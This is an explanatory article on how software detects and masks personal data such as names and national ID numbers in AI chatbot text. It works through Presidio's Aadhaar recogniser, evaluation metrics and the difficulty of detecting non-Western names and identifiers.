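# Detecting Personal Data in AI Chat Text Outside Western Countries

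## How personal data in chat text is found and masked

Personal data is information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable person. "Personal data" is the legal term; engineers usually write PII, for personally identifiable information. People type a good deal of it into AI chatbots, often because the task requires it, as when they paste in a CV to have it improved. The chatbot's operator receives the text and may store it, analyse it or train new models on it.

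A detector is a program that finds personal data in text and labels each stretch of it, called a span, with a type such as name or phone number. Masking replaces each span with a placeholder such as [NAME]. Personal data that the detector misses stays in the text, which engineers call leakage. The opposite error, over-masking, removes harmless words that the user or an analyst needed. Recall is the share of the personal data in a text that the detector finds, and precision is the share of what it marks that is personal data. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. Engineers built and tested most detectors on English and other European text, and recall is often lower on other text.

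### One message, from typing to storage

Suppose that a woman in Kanpur, in northern India, types this to a chatbot:

> Mera naam Sunita Yadav hai. Ration card ke liye ek application likh do please. Address: Hanuman Mandir ke peeche, Kanpur. Phone 98765 43210, Aadhaar 1234 5678 9012.

The woman and her numbers are fictitious. The message is Hindi in Latin letters with English words mixed in, and it means: "My name is Sunita Yadav. Please write an application for a ration card. Address: behind the Hanuman temple, Kanpur." Her phone number follows, and then her Aadhaar number, the twelve-digit identifier that the Indian state issues to residents. A perfect detector would mark four spans and leave this:

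> Mera naam [NAME] hai. Ration card ke liye ek application likh do please. Address: [ADDRESS]. Phone [PHONE], Aadhaar [ID NUMBER].

A chatbot can still write the letter from the masked text, using placeholders for the details. A worse detector might mistake the Hindu god Hanuman for a private person, or mask "Kanpur" but leave the temple unmasked.

The detector can run on the user's own phone or laptop. *The Cloud Sees PERSON, You See Your Name* (2026), by the developer of the AI chat platform Monadic Chat, describes a local detector that replaces personal data with numbered placeholders before the app sends a message. When the reply arrives, the app restores the real values wherever the model kept the placeholders. *Rescriber* (2024) tested a browser extension meant to reduce what people disclose to ChatGPT, with one version running on the device and another in the cloud. A cloud detector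 has to receive the raw text in order to check it.

Companies often put the detector on a gateway instead, a server of their own between the chat application and the model's provider. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* documents one such gateway, which can call Presidio, a widely used open-source detector that Microsoft originally developed. In "pre_call" mode, the gateway masks the message before the model receives it. Microsoft warns in its instructions that the model's reply can contain the placeholders, so the gateway needs another step to handle them. An administrator also sets a language for the detector, such as English or German. Sunita's message mixes two languages, with one written in the other's alphabet, so no single setting fits it well.

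A detector can also work only on the chat log, the stored record of the user's and chatbot's messages and the related technical data. In LiteLLM's "logging_only" mode, the model gets Sunita's real name and number, and the gateway masks the copy that goes into storage. This protects her from anyone who later reads or steals the log, but not from the provider, which has already processed the unmasked request.

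Finally, an operator can mask stored conversations before publishing them or using them as training data. WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, was masked using named-entity recognition (NER), in which a trained model labels names of people, places and organisations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) then categorised 5,000 WildChat conversations and still found frequent sensitive information of kinds that personal-data detectors do not cover. For example, a person can describe an illness or a divorce without writing anything that a detector is designed to label.

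Masking at any of these points protects personal data only in the steps that follow. An operator who masks just before training still holds the unmasked log, and data protection laws, including India's, apply to that log.

### Four kinds of detector

Written patterns are the oldest detection method. A regular expression describes the shape of a string, so "five digits, a space, five digits" matches Sunita's phone number. Engineers add context words, such as a nearby "phone", to raise confidence in a match. They also add checksums, which are digits computed from a number's other digits, to rule out impossible numbers. Names have no fixed shape, so Presidio adds an NER model for them. Patterns run fast, and a person can see why one matched. *The effectiveness of personal data detection in LLM-based Conversational Agents*, by Paracuellos, Such and colleagues, names two persistent weaknesses: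 people write the same item in many ways, and different items can look alike. On 4,047 real ChatGPT prompts, Presidio mistook a passport number for a US driver's licence. It found practically everything else that the test's labels marked, but only about one in six of its detections was right. The near-perfect recall deserves some suspicion, because the test may have had little chance of catching what Presidio misses. The labels include one of Presidio's own type names, and the paper lists the dataset's creators among researchers who had used Presidio as a baseline or for labelling.

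A token classifier learns from labelled examples. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability for every label on a fixed list. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that is small enough to run in a web browser or on a laptop. It has four labels for each of eight types of personal data, marking the beginning, inside and end of a span and a span of one token. With one more label for ordinary text, that makes 33. A decoding step then chooses the best-scoring sequence of labels that forms proper spans, so an "end of name" cannot appear without a beginning. The fixed list limits this method, because adding a type means training the model again. Privacy Filter has no type for national identifiers, so it would have to label Sunita's Aadhaar number as an "account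 number". *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) presents an even smaller classifier that covers twelve kinds of structured identifier but has no type for names or street addresses.

Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, removed the fixed list. The operator writes the wanted types in plain words at run time, for instance "person", "landmark" and "Aadhaar number", and the model reads them together with the text. It turns each type into a vector q and each candidate span of up to twelve words into a vector S, and scores the pair as

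score = σ(S · q)

where σ squeezes the product into a value between 0 and 1. Spans that score above 0.5 remain in play, and the program picks the highest-scoring ones that do not overlap. Being able to name a type does not guarantee finding it, though. The original training text was entirely English. On a test of general names, the version built on a multilingual base model reached an F1 of 0.42 in English and 0.28 in Hindi; the version built on an English one fell to 0.11 in Hindi and below 0.01 in Bengali. Newer models descend from this design. One that Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, adapted to personal data covers 42 types and learned from 4,910 synthetic texts in several languages. Most popular models of this family process the type names again with every message, so, as Hsu and Berlin point out, each added type or longer description costs computing time on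 all traffic.

The fourth approach is to ask a general language model. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, for example, Uppala (2026) instructed GPT-4o to return all personal data in a text as a list of exact strings. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that the character positions a model returns are not always reliable, so their program searches the original message for each returned string. A language model can use context that no pattern captures, such as an earlier sentence that explains what a number is, but it is slow. Paracuellos and colleagues prompted three models with three to four billion parameters each. These took 9 to 24 seconds per message, compared with 0.12 for Presidio, and found only about a third of the labelled data. Much larger models do better, but they usually run on a provider's servers, so Sunita's message would be sent there unmasked, which a cautious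 operator wants to avoid.

### What people disclose in shared chats

In *Chatbot Confessions* (Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, 2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues used a pattern stage followed by a prompted language model to produce one of the largest counts of personal data in real chats. They analysed 100,342 conversations: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft Copilot. The users had created public links to these chats, and search engines and web archives had picked the links up, which many users probably did not expect. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a similar collection, which included the text of alleged non-disclosure agreements and chats from people trying to understand their relationships.

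The researchers collected the chats in August 2025 and kept only what users had typed. Regular expressions first replaced structured items, such as email addresses and card numbers, with coded placeholders. The open-weight model gpt-oss:20b, running on the team's own machine, then read the remaining text with instructions that listed 44 kinds of private data in twelve categories. It gave each finding a risk score. References to public figures were not supposed to be included. A question about the format of US Social Security numbers counted as a finding even if it contained no actual number, but the scoring rules kept it below the top risk level.

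The pipeline flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%, with 9,623 findings. It rated about three quarters of the findings low-risk. Another 1,984 were high-risk, typically a name or email address next to health, money or work details, and 247 were critical, such as passwords or identifiable health records. Location was the largest category with 3,485 findings, ahead of profile data such as names and jobs with 2,217. The model's errors may explain this order. In 200 of the conversations that three privacy experts annotated by hand, the model flagged location about twice as often as the experts did, in many cases because it counted a bare city name. It flagged profile data little more than half as often as they did.

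Long conversations carried more risk. The pipeline flagged 20% of the 2,036 conversations that it had to split into several pieces. In those, 60% of the findings were in the last quarter of the user's messages. Users may become less careful as a chat goes on, but Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead give the specifics late in a task.

The 8.1% figure is weak evidence about private chats. Mollaeefar and colleagues call it a lower bound because they assume people would share their more harmless conversations. That assumption is plausible, but their own data show that the rate depends strongly on who shares what. Their counts work out at 7% of the ChatGPT conversations, 10% of the Gemini ones and 37% of the Copilot ones. The figures also leave out uploaded files, and the categories omit religion, political opinion and sexual orientation. The study gives no breakdown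 by language, so readers can't tell how many of the chats were in Hindi or Korean, or whether the pipeline worked as well on those as on English.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

The experts checked 200 conversations, and their results give the four counts used to calculate most scores in this field. Here, each count is a number of whole conversations.

| | Experts found a disclosure | Experts found none |
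|---|---|---|
| Pipeline flagged it | 69 (true positives, TP) | 14 (false positives, FP) |
| Pipeline did not | 31 (false negatives, FN) | 86 (true negatives, TN) |

From these:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 69 / 100 = 0.69

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 69 / 83 = 0.83

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75

F1 is the harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average does. It treats leakage and over-masking as equally bad. F-beta drops that assumption:

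Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The pipeline's recall is lower than its precision, so its score falls to 0.71 when β = 2 (F2), which gives recall more weight, and rises to 0.80 when β = 0.5, which favors precision. An operator who worries more about leaks than over-masking should look at F2, which de Bourcy and colleagues measured alongside F1 when they chose settings for Privacy Filter.

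A detector's precision on a test set does not carry over to real traffic, because precision depends on how common personal data is. Suppose a gateway handles a million messages a day and 1% of them contain a national identifier. A detector with a recall of 0.90 that wrongly flags 1% of the clean messages will flag 9,000 messages correctly and 9,900 incorrectly, a precision of 0.48. On a test set where half the texts contain an identifier, the same detector's precision is 0.99. The *Chatbot Confessions* check used a stratified sample of 200 conversations, with a far higher share of disclosures than the whole collection. The pipeline wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 clean conversations in the sample. At that rate it would have flagged at least 14% of the whole collection, but it flagged only 8.1%. Its precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.69 on the sample may therefore not hold outside it.

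Hsu and Berlin fixed the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), before comparing detectors. Using 100,000 WildChat conversations, they set each detector's threshold, the confidence score above which it acts on a guess, so that no category raised a false alarm in more than 0.1% of conversations. They then measured recall on synthetic texts. For credit card, social security and tax numbers together, their own model reached 1.00 in English and 0.98 in French, but only 0.65 in Hindi and Telugu. A GLiNER model from NVIDIA scored 0.66 in English and 0.41 in Hindi. An operator who tunes Hsu and Berlin's model for few false alarms may therefore miss about a third of these numbers in Hindi or Telugu while missing none in English.

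Recall also depends on how the test data is labelled. The dataset behind those figures originally labelled the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the texts under written definitions that require such evidence. The same output from their detector had a recall on social security numbers of 0.92 against the new labels and 0.24 against the old ones. The new labels favour their detector because it was trained on labels of the same kind, and two other language models, acting as judges, agreed with the new labels in only about 70% of the sampled disputes.

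Scores for several types of data can be averaged in two ways. Micro-averaging pools the counts of all types, so common types dominate, while macro-averaging computes a score for each type and takes the mean. In the test by Paracuellos and colleagues, Presidio's micro recall was 1.00 and its macro recall was 0.88. The entire gap came from the one passport number it misclassified.

### When a marked span counts as correct

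Counting spans instead of conversations requires a rule for near misses. Under exact matching, a detected span is correct only if its type, first character and last character all match the label. If a detector marks "Sunita Yadav hai" ("is Sunita Yadav") instead of "Sunita Yadav", the program records a false negative and a false positive, although her name has not leaked. Partial matching, as Vats and colleagues define it, accepts any overlap with a labelled span of the same type, which can be too lenient. If a detector marks only "Kanpur" in "Hanuman Mandir ke peeche, Kanpur" as an address, it gets full credit even though the temple that locates the house stays in the text. Their intermediate rule, fuzzy matching, requires an overlap of at least half of the shorter span. It would also accept this detection, because the shorter span is "Kanpur" itself.

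Some researchers count tokens instead of spans. De Bourcy and colleagues report that, in a single run on a test with passwords and keys in program code, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.84 by tokens and 0.62 by exact spans.

The choice of matching rule can reverse a ranking. Vats and colleagues scored the same outputs on 1,000 multilingual texts under both rules. With partial matching, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.51 and GLiNER 0.32. With exact matching, Privacy Filter dropped to 0.17 and GLiNER only to 0.29, probably in part because Privacy Filter marks broad units, such as a whole address, where the test labels smaller pieces. Vats and colleagues treat partial matching as their main measure, while the original GLiNER paper and Hsu and Berlin's span scores use exact matching. Comparing a 0.5 from Vats and colleagues with a 0.3 from one of the others therefore does not show which detector is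 better.

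## How a detector recognises an Aadhaar number

Sunita's Aadhaar number, 1234 5678 9012, is invalid because no Aadhaar number starts with 0 or 1, so a strict detector would leave it in her message. The documentation for python-stdnum, an open-source library for checking standard numbers, gives the other rules in *stdnum.in_.aadhaar*. The last of the twelve digits is a checksum computed from the first eleven with the Verhoeff algorithm. The number cannot be a palindrome, which rules out 2222 2222 2222. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) generates the numbers at random, so they contain no birth date or region code to check. Suppose Sunita had instead typed the library's specimen, 2341 2341 2346, which meets all of these rules.

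Most commercial detectors are closed source, but anyone can read Presidio's code and trace how it processes an Aadhaar number. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that its teams have used Presidio when connecting language models in companies with strict data-sharing controls, and warns that it isn't foolproof.

### The number's path through Presidio

Presidio has a separate small program, called a recogniser, for each type of personal data. According to its *Changelog*, Presidio added the Aadhaar recogniser in February 2024, then turned it off by default in a July 2025 release, along with ten others for India, Australia, Singapore and Spain. The stated reason was to avoid false positives. None of the eleven recognisers is for the US. An operator who knows that the Aadhaar recogniser is off can turn it back on in a configuration file or with a few lines of code.

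With its default settings, Presidio may still catch some Aadhaar numbers by mistaking them for US bank account numbers. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* describes a US bank account number as any 8 to 17 digits. An Aadhaar number typed without spaces, such as 234123412346, fits that description, so Presidio can return it as a US bank account number with a low score. The same number typed with spaces has no run of eight digits, so it does not match.

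Every request to Presidio declares one language, and the code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* selects only the recognisers registered for exactly that language. The Aadhaar recogniser is registered for English by default. If a gateway declares Sunita's message as Hindi, Presidio does not look for an Aadhaar number unless the operator has registered a second copy of the recogniser for Hindi. If the gateway declares the message as English, Presidio looks for the number but uses an English NER model to look for a Hindi name.

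The recogniser then searches the text with two regular expressions:

> \b[0-9]{12}\b
>
> \b[0-9]{4}[- :][0-9]{4}[- :][0-9]{4}\b

The first pattern matches twelve digits in a row. The second matches three groups of four digits with a space, hyphen or colon between them. Presidio added these separators only in September 2025, so earlier versions apparently missed the number in its standard printed form. A number with two spaces in a row, or with a space after only one of the groups, still doesn't match.

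The "\b" at each end stands for a word boundary, a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character or the end of the text. It stops the pattern from matching twelve digits inside a longer number. It also blocks a match when a letter from any script touches the number, as in "Aadhaar234123412346".

Both patterns define a digit as [0-9], which excludes the digits of Devanagari, the script in which Hindi is normally written. Presidio therefore misses the same specimen written as २३४१ २३४१ २३४६. Replacing [0-9] with "\d" would fix this, because "\d" matches digits of any script in Python, the language Presidio is written in, and the rest of the recogniser's code would handle Devanagari digits correctly. Presidio's recogniser for Australian tax numbers already uses "\d". Many people who write Hindi type the digits 0 to 9, so this problem probably causes fewer misses than the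 wrong language setting.

A match from either pattern starts with a confidence score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the code names both patterns "Very Weak". The recogniser then removes the separators and checks the first digit, the Verhoeff checksum and the palindrome rule. If the number passes, its score rises to 1.0. Otherwise the score falls to 0 and Presidio discards the match.

Only after that does Presidio look for context words, which for this type are "aadhaar" and "uidai". By default it checks the five words before a match and none after it. A context word raises the score by 0.35 or to 0.4, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1.0. In Microsoft's example, the words "zip code" raise the score of a five-digit US postcode from 0.01 to 0.4. This step has no effect on Aadhaar numbers, because a valid number already scores 1.0 and an invalid one has already been discarded. Microsoft's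 list of types still names context as one of the detection methods for Aadhaar numbers.

Last comes the threshold. Presidio's default is 0, which keeps every match that still has a positive score. Since an Aadhaar match ends with either 1.0 or nothing, no threshold makes any difference to it, whereas for types with graded scores the choice matters a great deal. With the recogniser turned on and the text declared as English, the outcomes are:

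| Text | Pattern | Checks | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar 2341 2341 2346 | matches | pass | 1.0 |
| 2341 2341 2346, with no context word | matches | pass | 1.0 |
| Aadhaar 2341 2341 2347 | matches | checksum fails | none |
| Aadhaar 1234 5678 9012 | matches | first digit fails | none |
| Aadhaar २३४१ २३४१ २३४६ | no match | not run | none |

### The Verhoeff checksum by hand

A checksum that only adds up digits cannot notice when someone swaps two of them, because 4 + 6 equals 6 + 4. The Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published a scheme in 1969 that replaces addition with an operation in which order matters. Written as a ∘ b, it combines two digits into one:

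- if a and b are both below 5: a ∘ b = (a + b) mod 5
- if only b is 5 or more: a ∘ b = 5 + ((a + b) mod 5)
- if only a is 5 or more: a ∘ b = 5 + ((a − b) mod 5)
- if both are 5 or more: a ∘ b = (a − b) mod 5

Here "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5, and −1 mod 5 is 4. The rules come from the geometry of a regular pentagon. The digits 0 to 4 stand for its rotations and 5 to 9 for its reflections, and a rotation followed by a reflection generally gives a different result from doing the reflection first.

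Before combining the digits, the algorithm replaces each one according to its position. Eight digits form a ring, 0 → 1 → 5 → 8 → 9 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 0, and the other two swap with each other, 3 ↔ 6. The rightmost digit stays as it is, the next moves one step, the one after that two steps, and so on. The running value starts at 0, and each replaced digit is combined with it in turn. For 2341 2341 2346, reading from the right:

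| Digit | Steps | Becomes | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, 4 moves one step round the ring and becomes 2, and 6 ∘ 2 = 5 + ((6 − 2) mod 5) = 9. The last running value is 0, so the number is valid. If the final digit is 7 instead of 6, the calculation ends on 1, and both Presidio and python-stdnum reject the number.

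The algorithm catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two different neighbouring digits. It catches single-digit errors because, once any eleven digits are fixed, only one value of the remaining digit brings the result to 0. This also limits what a detector can learn from the checksum, because exactly one of the ten strings that share their first eleven digits passes, whether or not anybody has ever held that number.

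### How much a valid checksum proves

Suppose that a company's chat logs contain 50 real Aadhaar numbers and 1,000 other twelve-digit strings that start with 2 to 9. Some might be order numbers, and others the twelve-digit references that UPI, India's instant-payment system, gives to each transaction. A detector that relies on the pattern alone marks all 1,050 and has a precision of about 5%. With the checksum, about 100 of the other strings pass:

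precision = 50 / (50 + 100) = 33%

The checksum has removed 900 false alarms, but two thirds of the remaining 150 detections are still wrong. Presidio gives each of them a score of 1.0. That score means only that the string passed the checks, so an operator should not read it as a probability.

A valid checksum doesn't show that UIDAI has issued the number. About 80 billion twelve-digit strings meet the format and checksum rules, and UIDAI has issued roughly 1.4 billion numbers, so fewer than 2% of the valid strings belong to anyone. Confirming that a particular number has been issued requires checking UIDAI's records.

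Phone numbers cause more systematic confusion. An Indian mobile number has ten digits, but with the country code 91 in front it has twelve and starts with 9. Written without spaces, it matches the pattern, and one in ten such numbers passes the checksum. Sunita's number becomes 919876543210, which fails the checksum. If its last digit were 6, it would pass, and Presidio would report an Aadhaar number with a score of 1.0. The more usual format, +91 98765 43210, matches neither of Presidio's patterns because the groups have the wrong lengths.

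An operator could exclude every string that starts with 91 followed by a 6, 7, 8 or 9, as Indian mobile numbers do. That would also exclude about one real Aadhaar number in 200, since UIDAI assigns them at random. For masking, the exclusion is hardly worth that loss. Phone numbers are personal data too, and the operator presumably wants to mask them, so a collision only produces the wrong placeholder. Microsoft's code removes duplicate detections only when they have the same type, so it can return both a phone number and an Aadhaar number for the same digits and leave the choice to the next program. Collisions with order numbers and payment references do more damage, because a customer who asks a support chatbot about a failed payment needs the reference to stay in the text.

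### Rules that also look for a keyword

Nearby words have no effect on Presidio's Aadhaar score, but they change the score in Purview, Microsoft's commercial product for controlling sensitive data in companies. Purview assigns a confidence of 85 when the pattern matches, the checksum passes and a keyword is within 300 characters, and 75 when only the keyword is missing. It calls the second case "medium confidence", while Presidio scores it as 1.0. The recommended level is 85, so an operator who follows the recommendation ignores valid numbers that have no keyword nearby.

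The effect of requiring a keyword depends on how people write. If a keyword accompanies 40 of the 50 real numbers in the example and 4 of the 100 other strings that pass the checksum, requiring one raises precision from 33% to 91% and lowers recall from 100% to 80%. These shares are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real ones in its own logs.

A window of 300 characters suits contracts and emails better than chat. Sunita's message is less than 170 characters, so the word "Aadhaar" is close enough to support any twelve-digit string in it. If she wrote her phone number as twelve unbroken digits and it passed the checksum, Purview's rule would give it 85. Presidio's window of five words would be more selective if Presidio's score for this type depended on it. It also leaves out the words after the number, so it would miss the keyword in "2341 2341 2346 mera Aadhaar number hai"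 ("2341 2341 2346 is my Aadhaar number").

The choice of keywords also matters, because people spell the name in many ways. Purview's list has "aadhaar", "aadhar", "aadhar#", "uid", "uidai" and the Hindi spelling आधार. Spirion (2023), another vendor, suggests two more, "adhar" and "adhaar". Palo Alto Networks' *National ID* documents keywords in Hindi and English. Presidio's two words include neither the Hindi spelling nor any misspelling. That omission is harmless only because the context step has no effect on Aadhaar detection. An operator who changes the recogniser so that context counts should extend the list first.

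The vendors' patterns also differ in small ways that affect whether a number is detected. Purview accepts an optional space or dash after the fourth and eighth digits, so "23412341 2346" matches. Trellix's *Indian Aadhaar Number* allows spaces but no hyphens. Spirion's suggested pattern allows any number of spaces and hyphens, but it requires a space, a line break or the end of the text directly after the last digit. That pattern, as written, would miss Sunita's number because she put a full stop after it.

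### Numbers that strict checking misses

Presidio, Purview and Trellix all require a valid checksum. UIDAI's check digit helps people such as clerks filling in forms to reject typing errors. A detector should catch mistyped numbers too, because they can still reveal their owners. Suppose Sunita gets one digit wrong. For each of the twelve positions, exactly one other digit would make the number valid, so at most twelve valid numbers differ from the one she typed by a single digit, and her real number is among them. Anyone who reads the log can list them in seconds. Presidio will not mask the mistyped number, even directly after the word "Aadhaar", because a number with one wrong digit always fails the checksum.

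Presidio treats a failed checksum less strictly for Italian tax codes. The recogniser returns no validation result instead of a negative one, so the match keeps its starting score of 0.3, and a context word such as "codice fiscale" can raise it to 0.65. If an operator changed the Aadhaar recogniser in the same way, a mistyped number after "Aadhaar" would score 0.4, while other twelve-digit strings with a wrong checksum and no context word would stay at 0.01. With a threshold between those two values, the detector would mask the mistyped number and ignore most order numbers. It would also mask an order number that followed the word "Aadhaar", which seems a reasonable trade-off.

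A user may also press Enter too early and split a number across two messages, such as "2341 2341" and "2346", so that neither contains twelve digits. Presidio analyses each text separately, so the operator has to join a user's recent messages before checking them. Joining also creates false matches, for example when a four-digit amount follows an eight-digit booking number. By the time a gateway can join the two messages, it may have sent the first to the model's provider, though the provider then has only part of the number. Joining is easier in stored logs, where all the messages are available at once.

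People often give only the last four digits, and whether a detector should flag these is partly a policy question. python-stdnum can display the specimen as XXXX XXXX 2346, following the Indian IT ministry's masking guidelines, so the ministry evidently considers four digits safe enough to show. With about 1.4 billion numbers in use, some 140,000 people share the same last four digits. But a chat log rarely contains those digits alone. Combined with "Sunita Yadav" and "Kanpur", they may well identify one person, and someone who already has a list of Aadhaar holders could use them to confirm a match.

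None of the rules above covers an Aadhaar number given only by its last four digits. An operator could catch "Aadhaar ending 2346" with a pattern for four digits soon after the word "Aadhaar". Without such a keyword, a four-digit pattern would be useless because years, prices and times have the same form, and the operator would need something like a language model to tell them apart.

### What other national identifiers allow

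Aadhaar numbers are hard to detect because every digit except the last is random. Other countries put a birth date or a place into the number, so a program has more to test, but the number alone also reveals more about its owner. The table compares six identifiers and gives the odds that a random string of the right length passes the checks for each. Real text is less random, so the odds show how selective a check is but do not predict the rate of false alarms.

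| Identifier | Form | What a pattern and checksum can settle | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN, India's tax number | 10 characters: five letters, four digits, one letter | The shape, and a fourth letter that is P for an individual | Whether a product code or password of the same shape is a PAN |
| Resident identity number, China | 18 characters, the last a digit or X | Region code, full birth date and checksum. Date and checksum together pass about 1 string in 24,000 | Very little, apart from whether the number exists |
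| CPF, Brazil's tax number | 11 digits, often written NNN.NNN.NNN-NN | Two check digits, which pass 1 string in 100 | Whether 11 digits without punctuation are a CPF or a mobile number with its area code |
| Resident registration number, South Korea | 13 digits, usually with a hyphen after the sixth | Birth date and a digit for sex and century, which pass about 1 string in 70. The older numbers' checksum makes that 1 in 700 | Whether a newer number contains a typing error |
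| NIK, Indonesia | 16 digits | Region code and birth date, with 40 added to the day for women. The date passes about 1 string in 14 | Whether the digits are a NIK or a payment card number, as the NIK has no checksum |
| NIN, Nigeria | 11 digits | A Verhoeff checksum in Presidio's recogniser, which passes 1 string in 10 | Whether the digits are a NIN or a phone number in local form, which also has 11 |

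A pattern and checksum are nearly enough to identify a Chinese number, while detecting a Nigerian one depends mostly on the surrounding words. The Indian PAN is in between. Its mix of letters and digits is rare in ordinary text, but Presidio ignores case by default, so a password such as "hello1234x" has the right format. Microsoft's recogniser uses only a pattern and context words for the PAN and does not compute the final check letter. Unlike with Aadhaar, the context words do change the score. Microsoft's list of types wrongly gives the PAN twelve characters, so a pattern written from that description would miss every valid one.

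Patterns that rely on a word boundary, written "\b", can miss numbers in Chinese and Korean text. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Python counts a Chinese character as a letter. When digits directly follow 身份证号 ("identity card number"), there is no boundary before them, so a pattern that starts with "\b" finds nothing. Korean has spaces, but it attaches endings such as 입니다 ("is") directly to the number, so there is no boundary after it. Presidio's developers changed the Korean pattern in February 2026 to use conditions on the neighbouring characters, probably for this reason. A condition that only forbids another digit next to the number works in both scripts, and it would also work when a Hindi word is typed next to an Aadhaar number without a space.

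A correct rule can also go out of date, as it has in South Korea. Presidio applies the Korean checksum only to numbers issued before October 2020, because newer ones have no check digit. A detector that requires a valid checksum for every number would miss about nine in ten of the newer ones. Many of the newer numbers belong to young children, whose parents type them into a chat, and others belong to people who have received a replacement. Without the checksum, a detector depends on the birth date, the seventh digit and the hyphen. The hyphen helps distinguish the number from Thailand's national identifier, which also has thirteen digits.

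Coverage depends partly on who volunteers to write a recogniser. The changelog credits individual contributors for the Korean, Thai and Nigerian ones, the last of which was added in March 2026. Microsoft's January 2026 list had six Indian types but none for China, Brazil or Indonesia. An operator in Brazil or Indonesia would have to write its own recogniser, which Presidio allows.

Each recogniser adds its own false alarms. For example, an eleven-digit string that fails as a Brazilian CPF can still match as a Nigerian NIN. An operator that serves mainly Indian users would do better to enable only the Indian recognisers, and register them for both Hindi and English, than to turn on every recogniser available.

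## Names that follow other conventions, and tests that swap one name for another

Unlike an Aadhaar number, a name has no fixed length or checksum, so a detector has to rely on the word itself and the words around it. This is difficult even in English. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala ran OpenAI's detector on English customer-support text and measured an F1 of 0.98 for email addresses but only 0.39 for people's names. Other languages and naming customs make the task harder.

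### Why detectors miss names

English marks names with capital letters, but Indian scripts have no capitals, so nothing in the letters of सुनीता यादव ("Sunita Yadav" in Devanagari) shows that it is a name. A name's position is also a weaker clue, because speakers of Hindi, Urdu, Telugu and Odia can reorder words without changing a sentence's meaning, as *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Named Entity Recognition Models For Indian Languages* (2024) points out.

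The lack of capitals may matter less than it seems. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, used English news to train a version of BERT, an early Google language model, that ignores capitals. This version found 98.1% of the words in people's names and did better than the one that keeps capitals. A model can evidently find names without capitals if it learns from enough labelled text. Indian languages have less labelled text, and *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language resources, still lists the shortage as a difficulty for NER.

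Uppala's scores by language also suggest that the script is not the main cause. On people's names in encyclopedic text, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.20 in Bengali, 0.14 in Chinese, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Ukrainian scored low even though it has capital letters, and Italian, which uses the Latin alphabet, scored only 0.05. Uppala checked whether the model does worse in languages whose words it splits into more pieces, but it splits Bengali words into more pieces than Farsi ones and scored higher in Bengali. The most plausible remaining explanation is that the model saw more of some languages than others in training, which Uppala could not measure. All of these scores may be low partly because Privacy Filter looks for private people, while encyclopedic text is mostly about public ones.

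Many Indonesians have a single name, like the former president Suharto. A detector trained on English news has learned mostly from examples of a first name followed by a surname, so a single name gives it fewer clues. In South India, people often put initials before the given name instead of a surname after it. In "K. R. Meena", the K might stand for the family's village, Karaikudi, and the R for her father, Raman. If a detector marks only "Meena", the initials stay in the text and help to identify her. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter can miss initials and regional naming conventions.

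Many Indian names are also ordinary words. Asha means "hope" and Kiran means "ray of light", so the Hindi phrase "asha ki kiran" can mean "a ray of hope" or, in a message about a mother and her daughter, "Asha's Kiran". In Assamese, Jon is both a name and the word for the moon, and *A Survey of Named Entity Recognition in Assamese and other Indian Languages* (2014) says that most Assamese names are also dictionary words.

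Endings and titles can be joined to a name. In Marathi, "to Sunita" is one word, "Sunitala", and Hindi speakers who add the respectful "ji" may type "Sunitaji". A program that looks for "Sunita" between word boundaries misses both. Masking all of "Sunitala" hides the name but also removes the ending, so the reader can no longer tell whether Sunita gave something or received it.

A name can also have several spellings in Latin letters, such as Lakshmi, Laxmi and Luxmi. Spelling is similarly unsettled in Bhojpuri, Maithili and Magahi, three languages of northern India. *Development of a Dataset and a Deep Learning Baseline Named Entity Recognizer* (2020) gives three forms of one person's name and explains that such changes can express familiarity, informality or disrespect.

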